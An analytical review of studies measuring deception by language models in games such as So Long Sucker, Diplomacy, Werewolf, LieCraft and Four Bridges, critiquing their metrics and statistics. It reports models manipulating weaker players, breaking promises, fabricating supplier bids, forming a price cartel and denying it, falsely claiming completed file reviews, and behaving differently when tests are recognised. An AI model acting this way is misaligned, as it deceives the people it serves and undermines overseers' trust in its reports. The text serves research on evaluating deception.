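Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied negotiation in simulated nuclear crises in 2026, testing GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. A headline that appears alongside Messina's *AI Models Compete in Diplomacy Strategy Game Simulation* says that the models were willing to use nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. That figure measures escalation, not dishonesty. A player who threatens a nuclear strike and carries it out has kept its word, while one who bluffs may prevent a war. To measure honesty, an evaluator would have to compare each threat or assurance with the action that followed. The 95% is also hard to interpret as a measure of aggression,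 because it could depend on which options the simulation offered and whether a model had any reason to expect lasting consequences from a strike.

### So Long Sucker

John Nash and three other game theorists invented So Long Sucker in 1950 for four players, each with chips of a different color. Players add chips to piles and capture piles from one another. A player who runs out of chips is eliminated unless another player donates one. Players need allies to survive, but only one can win, so every alliance has to end.

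In January 2026, a researcher used the game to compare Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. The four models played 146 games against each other, and four copies of Gemini played another 16. Apart Research's *Deception Scales* presents the 146 mixed games, with the headline finding that deception increases with complexity. In its main chart, which is labeled as showing games with conversation, Gemini's win rate rises from 9% with three chips per player to 90% with seven, while GPT-OSS's falls from 67% to 10%.

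The three-chip figures in that chart actually come from silent games. The full results look rather different.

| Model | 3 chips, silent | 3 chips, talking | 7 chips, silent | 7 chips, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3% | 34.9% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4% | 32.6% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.7% | 16.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

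When players could talk, Gemini and GPT-OSS were about equally successful in short games, and Gemini led in long ones. The lead reversed only in the silent games, where GPT-OSS won most of the short ones and Gemini won most of the long ones. Gemini cannot have won those games by lying in conversation, because players couldn't send messages. It may have planned further ahead or kept better track of the chips.

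Conversation seemed to help Gemini. In short games, its win rate was about 26 percentage points higher when players could talk. The percentages are consistent with 43 games per condition, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In long games, its win rate was 20 points higher, but those percentages are consistent with only ten games per condition, or nine wins instead of seven. These results don't show that talking, let alone lying, mattered more in longer games.

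Gemini's messages still show manipulation. It repeatedly offered to hold other players' chips for safekeeping in what it called an "alliance bank", promised to donate them back, and later announced that the bank was closed. The researcher observed that Gemini often avoided technically false statements and misled others through omission and official-sounding language. An evaluator who checked only whether statements about the board were true would miss much of this behavior. But the promise to return the chips is easy to track because the game records every donation.

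The other measures of deception are less convincing. *Deception Scales* counts 237 "gaslighting phrases" from Gemini and 45 from GPT-OSS. The 237 consist of four expressions: "Look at the board" (89), "Obviously" (67), "As promised" (45) and "You're hallucinating" (36). A player can use any of them honestly, and "Look at the board" directs other players to the actual state of the game. Each use would have to be compared with that state to tell whether it was deceptive.

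Players could also write private thoughts, and the researcher found 107 cases in which these contradicted a public statement. In one, which is good evidence of a lie, a player privately planned to ally with Blue against Yellow and then betray Blue, while telling Yellow that the two of them could win together. But the count depends on how much each model wrote in private. *Deception Scales* also lists nine private contradictions for GPT-OSS, which never used the private channel, so these must come from somewhere else or be a mistake.

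Apart Research describes GPT-OSS as a "bullshitter" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of a speaker who doesn't care whether what he says is true. An empty private channel is weak evidence for this, because the channel is optional and a model can keep track of the truth without using it.

### Stronger and weaker opponents

In the 16 games among copies of Gemini, the alliance bank did not appear. The copies instead referred 377 times to a "rotation protocol" for taking turns fairly. The researcher concluded that Gemini exploits weaker models and cooperates with equals, so a model that behaves well under a capable overseer might manipulate less capable people.

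Duffy and colleagues suggest something similar about Kimi-K2, which bullied Devstral-Small's Italy in one game but gave in to o3's Russia in another. In the game against o3, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and had a defensible position, but it surrendered Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire. Russia took the city and moved on Ankara the next turn. When Turkey had almost nothing left, Russia offered it an honorable exit and promised not to trouble it in future games. Turkey accepted and passed on information about Italy's plans.

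Both comparisons changed more than the opponent's strength. Kimi-K2 played a dominant France in one game and a threatened Turkey in the other, and a weak country often has to make concessions whoever its neighbor is. Four copies of Gemini may also cooperate because they all default to the same proposal, without judging one another to be equals. The researcher took the copies' roughly equal win rates as a sign of fair play, but four copies of any model will each win about a quarter of their games if the seats are equally good.

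A better test would be to save one position and replay it with different models as the opponent, keeping the country, units and earlier messages the same. If Kimi-K2 still made harsher demands of Devstral-Small than of o3, it would have to be responding to how the opponents wrote.

### When lying helps a player win

Betrayal and lying are different, and a player can benefit from one without the other. A commenter on *So Long Sucker*, a post about the experiment, points out that although the game requires betrayal, a player could openly state the probability that it will betray its partner and still offer a deal good enough to be accepted. The commenter suggests that against skilled opponents, the best strategy might even be never to lie.

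Suppose an alliance in Diplomacy gains a player half a supply center per turn, and a surprise attack on the ally would gain three centers at once but end the alliance. With ten turns left, the alliance is worth five centers, so the player should keep it. With four turns left, it is worth only two, so the player should attack. If the attack also made another player refuse to cooperate, and the attacker lost another half center per turn as a result, attacking would be better only with fewer than three turns left. Betrayal is therefore most tempting near the end of a game, or when nobody else will find out about it.

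A lie helps the liar only if it changes what the victim does. Suppose a player breaks a promise to an ally and gains three centers. If the same attack without the promise would have gained only one, because the ally would have defended itself, the lie added two centers. If the ally was too weak to defend itself anyway, the lie added nothing and could only damage the liar's reputation. Experienced players seem to take this risk seriously. In *Six Hours as a Weekend Dictator*, an account of a seven-person Diplomacy game, Carter (2026) reports that people in the competitive scene believe elite players can win without lying.

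The results for language models provide little evidence that the best liars win most. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the fewest promises of the four models that Duffy and colleagues tracked, yet its average benchmark score of 39.5 was close to Kimi-K2's 40.6. Mistral-Small broke promises more often than Gemini and averaged only 31.1. In Coup, Imran found that the more capable reasoning models tended to win more and to challenge other players' claims more successfully. Catching bluffs may therefore have helped them as much as bluffing did.

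o3's record in Diplomacy doesn't show that it needed deception to win. It led Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages, where it could not make false promises. With messages, it led by only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.79). The two leads don't differ enough to support Duffy and colleagues' suggestion that friendly relations held o3 back. Given the uncertainty implied by the two p-values, a difference of this size would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The games without messages do show that o3 was a strong tactical player, which could explain many of the wins that seemed to come from deceit.

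A direct test would start from a saved position in which one player has an ally with an exposed border. In some replays the player would have to tell the truth about its plans or say nothing, and in others it could lie. Counting the player's centers several turns after the attack, instead of right after it, would include the harm from lost trust. Repeating the test early and late in the game, and with allies of different strengths, would show when lying helps the player.

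## What behaviour in a game says about behaviour elsewhere

A model that lies well in a game may still be honest with the people who use it. Researchers distinguish a model's capability, what it can do, from its propensity, what it tends to do. Werewolf mostly measures capability, because players in the werewolf role have to lie. A game measures propensity only if players can also do well without deceiving anyone.

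Behaviour in a game can differ considerably from behaviour elsewhere. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure will use dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that models with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks because of tendencies such as risk aversion, and that those differences were predictable.

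Success in a game is good evidence of a capability, but failure is weak evidence that a model lacks it. In MineAmongUs, the three-dimensional game from *Lies We Can See*, GPT-5-mini won 58% of its games as an impostor at its usual reasoning setting and only 21% at a higher one. At the higher setting, the model kept postponing kills until no witness was near, which gave the crew time to finish its tasks. The extra reasoning probably did not make it less able to deceive.

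A model's propensity to deceive also varies with the game. In *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), models publicly announced a move and then chose one. Claude Opus 4.6 always kept to its announcement in Weakest Link, where the smallest contribution determines how well everyone does. It departed from its announcement 61.9% of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only one player needs to volunteer and each would prefer that someone else did. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% across six games. A rate from one game is therefore weak evidence of a model's honesty in general.

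### Lies that the rules permit

A common objection to these tests is that lying in Werewolf is not evidence of dishonesty, because the rules permit it and every player expects it. Game scholars call a setting where players suspend ordinary social rules a "magic circle". *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) argues that models recognize such settings and behave in ways they would not elsewhere.

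Suppose the werewolf role in Werewolf all but requires lying, so that an honest model would lie in 95% of games and a dishonest one in 99%. Seeing a model lie would then multiply the odds that it is dishonest by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, which is almost no evidence. If lying were optional and the rates were 10% and 60%, a lie would multiply the odds by six. An honesty benchmark that includes Werewolf, as BeHonest does according to *The Secret Agenda*, therefore risks mistaking good play for dishonesty.

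Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, raise a similar problem with MASK, the test that pressures models to lie. In one of its scenarios, a secret service agent has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a short story would. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction rather than lying.

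One reply is that the skill is real whatever the motive. No president read Gemini's answer, but the other players in Werewolf do form false beliefs and vote based on them. Smith and colleagues distinguish between this kind of deception, which depends on what the other party believes, and a learned habit. A dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner thinks. An experimenter can test for the difference by changing what the target knows and seeing whether the deceiver adapts. A game harness can do this easily, for example by telling an impostor that a witness saw it in Electrical and checking whether it still claims to have been in Medbay.

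Another reply is that a model may treat real work as a game. People usually know when a game is over, but a model has to infer its situation from text, and an agent with a sales target and several competitors receives text much like a game's rules. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, models run competing vending machines for a year. Claude Opus 5 earned a record average balance of $11,182. It also made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that called for refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In an earlier run that Futurism described, Claude organized a price cartel, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Both runs were simulations, so they don't show what Claude would do in a real shop.

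Models can often tell fiction from reality when prompted. Smith and colleagues found that after a MASK scenario, telling Gemini it could stop role-playing almost always made it drop the character. But when a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba, it was very hard to convince it otherwise. Smith and colleagues suggest that this more plausible prompt changed what Gemini believed. If so, a realistic but false setting could lead a model to make false statements that it believes, which would not be lies.

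### One game with ten stories

Olson and colleagues tested the effect of the setting by keeping a game's rules fixed and changing its story. They designed the game so that models could not rely on strategy guides for a familiar one. In the fantasy version, the players are adventurers on a quest. Other versions have realistic settings, such as a hospital, an insurance company or a police force.

Five players go on three missions. Before each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector, so no one has to take a deceptive role. Players then take turns choosing a card from a shared hand. Some cards help the mission and others sabotage it. Everyone sees which cards the group played but not who played them. After a discussion, the cooperators can accuse someone. Defectors earn a bonus if they play enough sabotage cards without a correct accusation. Defectors can blame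 bad luck, because even five ideal cooperators would have to play three sabotage cards in about 9% of missions.

Olson and colleagues chose rewards meant to give a lone defector an expected advantage of 3 to 10 points, to offset the risk of getting caught. A model that only maximises its score should therefore defect. The table shows how often six of the 12 models cooperated. The last column averages the results for eight realistic themes and excludes a crime theme with the ethics reversed, in which cooperators carry out the crime and defectors side with undercover police.

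| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Hospital | Eight realistic themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 99% | 100% | over 99% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 90% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 83% | 79% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 39% | 84% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 15% | 36% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 13% | 29% | 21% |

Cooperation across all 12 models averaged 60% in the fantasy theme and 75% in the realistic ones, and ten of the models cooperated more in the realistic themes. This supports the claim that an obvious game encourages deception. But realism can't be the only influence, because cooperation averaged just 54% in the finance theme. Gemma 3 27B cooperated every time in the insurance theme and only 12% of the time in the policing theme. Each figure for a single theme comes from roughly 90 choices per model, which is too few to draw firm conclusions from small differences.

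The results also show that willingness to defect is different from skill at it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 95% of the time but was the most successful defector, winning nearly half the games in which it defected. That rate may be based on only about 50 defections, nearly all in the fantasy and crime themes. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected 80% of the time but was less successful at it. When Olson and colleagues altered open models to remove their tendency to refuse requests, the Gemma and DeepSeek versions defected much more often, but the altered models were worse at carrying out their plans.

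A model can defect without lying. The abstract says that all the models were willing to "outright lie", but the published breakdown of successful deceptive speech gives little support for this. The share of outright falsehoods was zero for 10 of the 12 models, whose deceptive speech mostly steered the group's decisions or shifted blame. The breakdown leaves out failed deception, so it may miss some lies.

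### Deception among agents with the same goal

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, Shi, Zhang and colleagues went further and removed the deceptive role. Four copies of GPT-5.4 had to keep a settlement supplied with food and water for ten rounds. Each copy saw only the region it was in and could send one public and one private message per round. In some runs, all four had the goal of keeping the settlement alive. In others, each tried to finish with the most resources, and in still others the group had a mixture of goals.

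The agents with a shared goal deceived most often, in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for competing agents and 19.31% for mixed groups. These figures exclude messages that the researchers could not check.

The definition of deception probably explains much of this result. A program compared each report with a log of what the sender had observed. If an agent reported on a region it had never visited, the program counted this as a fabrication, even if the agent was accurately passing on another agent's message. The published rules also treat the word "found" as a claim about a discovery event, so they could flag an agent that "found" food that had been there from the start. Agents working together have more reason to pass on news, and they sent about twice as many messages as competing agents. Shi acknowledges that comparing reports with the actual state of the world would lower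 the fabrication rate.

Some reports really were false. In one example, from a smaller model, an agent reported three units of water in a forest that had none, in the first round, when it had no apparent reason to mislead its partners. Shi describes the cooperative agents' false reports as confabulation, which makes them failures of truthfulness more than of honesty. Competing agents' private messages were deceptive 43.7% of the time and their public ones 16.3%, a difference that is harder to explain as confusion. However, they sent only 87 private messages.

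In a separate measure, the study also counts withholding information through planned silence as deception. Each agent wrote a private plan before communicating, and a language model then judged whether the agent had planned any deception that followed. The last column of the table excludes rounds without a deceptive message.

| Agents' goals | Messages labeled deceptive | Rounds with planned deception | Share of those rounds without a deceptive message | Rounds with planned deception and a deceptive message |
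|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | 28.65% | 4.75% | 61.1% | 1.8% |
| Mixed | 19.31% | 10.15% | 85.2% | 1.5% |
| All competing | 21.65% | 24.65% | 92.9% | 1.8% |

Under this narrower definition, deception falls below 2% of each agent's rounds in every group, and the effect of the agents' goals almost disappears. The true rate of lying could be higher, since an agent can lie without writing down a plan to do so. The study shows more clearly that cooperating agents sent many unreliable reports and that competing agents withheld information. It does not show that cooperating agents lie more than competing ones.

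The prompt may have encouraged the agents' silence. In Shi's thesis, it told agents to consider "what's in your interest to share or keep private" and to write down their strategy, including what they would not share, although Shi and colleagues write that no prompt referred to deception or strategy. Agents may have written some of their plans to withhold information simply because they were instructed to.

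A better way to separate lies from mistakes is to vary whether a player benefits from lying. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) does this with 18 models in two-player games where a player sends a message about its move before choosing it. Mistakes would not become more common just because lying helped the player.

### A secret that nobody expects

*Four Bridges* avoids much of this uncertainty, because the harness gives one agent the relevant fact. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three contain food, which is worth 2 points to an agent alone there and less if agents share it. An agent that chooses the fourth, called the death room, loses a point. One agent knows which room that is, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. It is therefore harder here than in Werewolf to excuse deception on the grounds that every player expects it. However,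 the prompt instructs the agents to maximize their scores and informs the agent with the knowledge that it is secret. A model could take this as an instruction to keep quiet.

The full results cover eight models and vary even more than the earlier four-model figures. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the others in 6% of its games as the informed agent, while Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in all of theirs. These rates, like the earlier ones, count withholding information as deception. Without withholding, Grok's rate falls to 31%, but Claude Opus 5's is still at least 90%, because it suggested the death room to another agent in 90% of its games. Counting only false statements about the rooms or the agent's own knowledge would leave one case in 392 games. That definition is too narrow to be useful, since sending someone into a room known to be harmful is deceptive even if every sentence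 is true.

When a small change to the prompt let every agent know that one of them knew the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, and from 90% to zero in GPT-5.6 Sol. But the number of games classified as deceptive for a false statement rose from one to 42, mostly because agents denied having the information. The change therefore made models look more honest by the broad definition of deception but less honest by the narrow one. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal substantially changed the deception rate only in Claude Opus 5, where it fell from 100% to 76%.

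### Comparing games with other measures of honesty

If game behavior reflects a general tendency, models that deceive more in games should also do worse on honesty tests. *Lies We Can See* has the only known comparison of this kind, and it reports a weak correlation between impostor win rates and scores on the MASK honesty test. With only 12 models, the correlation's 95% interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.45, so the relationship could be fairly strong in either direction. Kimi-K2.5 and a Gemma 4 model had similar honesty scores, 58 and 55, but won 67% and 37% of their games as impostors.

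Even a precise result would be hard to interpret, because an impostor's win rate measures skill, while MASK is supposed to measure a tendency. A better comparison would use a game in which deception is optional and a record of how the same models behave in ordinary use. No published study appears to make this comparison, but *Four Bridges* cites a suitable 2026 experiment by Smyth and colleagues, in which agents had to review a set of files. In most runs the agents skipped some files, and in most of those runs they falsely claimed a complete review or hid the gap. Testing the same models in both the game and the file review would show whether models that steer others into the death room also misreport their work.

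Two honesty methods developed elsewhere also reduce deception in *Four Bridges*, which is some indirect evidence that behaviour in the game is connected to behaviour in other settings. One method cut Qwen3.6-27B's rate of deception from 86% to 6%, and the strongest version of the other cut it to zero.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than in ordinary use. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see particular system prompts in real use. The larger, newer models judged most MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written a MASK prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The questions may have made the models more likely to identify a test, so these answers don't show how often a model does so without being asked.

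If a model recognises that it is in a test or a game, its measured deception rate could be too low or too high. A model that suspects a safety test may behave unusually well, so *Four Bridges* argues that the deception rates it reports are, if anything, too low. But the paper also acknowledges that a model that sees only a harmless game may deceive more freely than it would at work.

The difference between LieCraft's fantasy and realistic themes has the same two possible explanations. Models may have cooperated more in the hospital theme because they took the consequences seriously, or because a story about secretly favoring some patients looks like a safety test. A researcher could test this by asking fresh copies of each model what they think each theme is for. If models cooperate as often in the realistic themes they take for real work as in those they take for tests, recognizing a test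 is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Rewarding better liars

A public ranking of how well models play the impostor gives developers a reason to build models that deceive well. Olson and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they chose not to build a training system for LieCraft, which they intend for observing deception. *GTBench* (2024), a benchmark of ten strategy games, likewise states that its researchers do not train models to bluff or defect. But once the code is public, anyone else can use a game's final score as a training reward.

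A benchmark can reduce the incentive for deception by scoring models higher when they deceive less, as one could with the rates in *Four Bridges*. Developers can also train models to play only the majority side. *Lies We Can See* trained a small Qwen model on examples of crewmates voting correctly. Over 16 games against a larger Qwen model's impostors, its crew ejected about 12 of the 32 impostors, up from six. Training on all the moves from games that crewmates had won raised the crew's win rate much more, from 13% to 50%, but did not increase the number of impostors ejected. These crewmates won mainly by finishing their tasks, so a developer who wants a lie detector should reward correct accusations rather than wins.

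Training a model to detect lies may make it better at telling them. In LieCraft, the models that made the most accurate accusations also tended to be the most successful defectors. General ability could explain that correlation. But when Sarkar and colleagues rewarded crewmates for exposing impostors, the crewmates sometimes invented evidence. A developer who trains a model only as a crewmate should therefore test it as an impostor before and after training.
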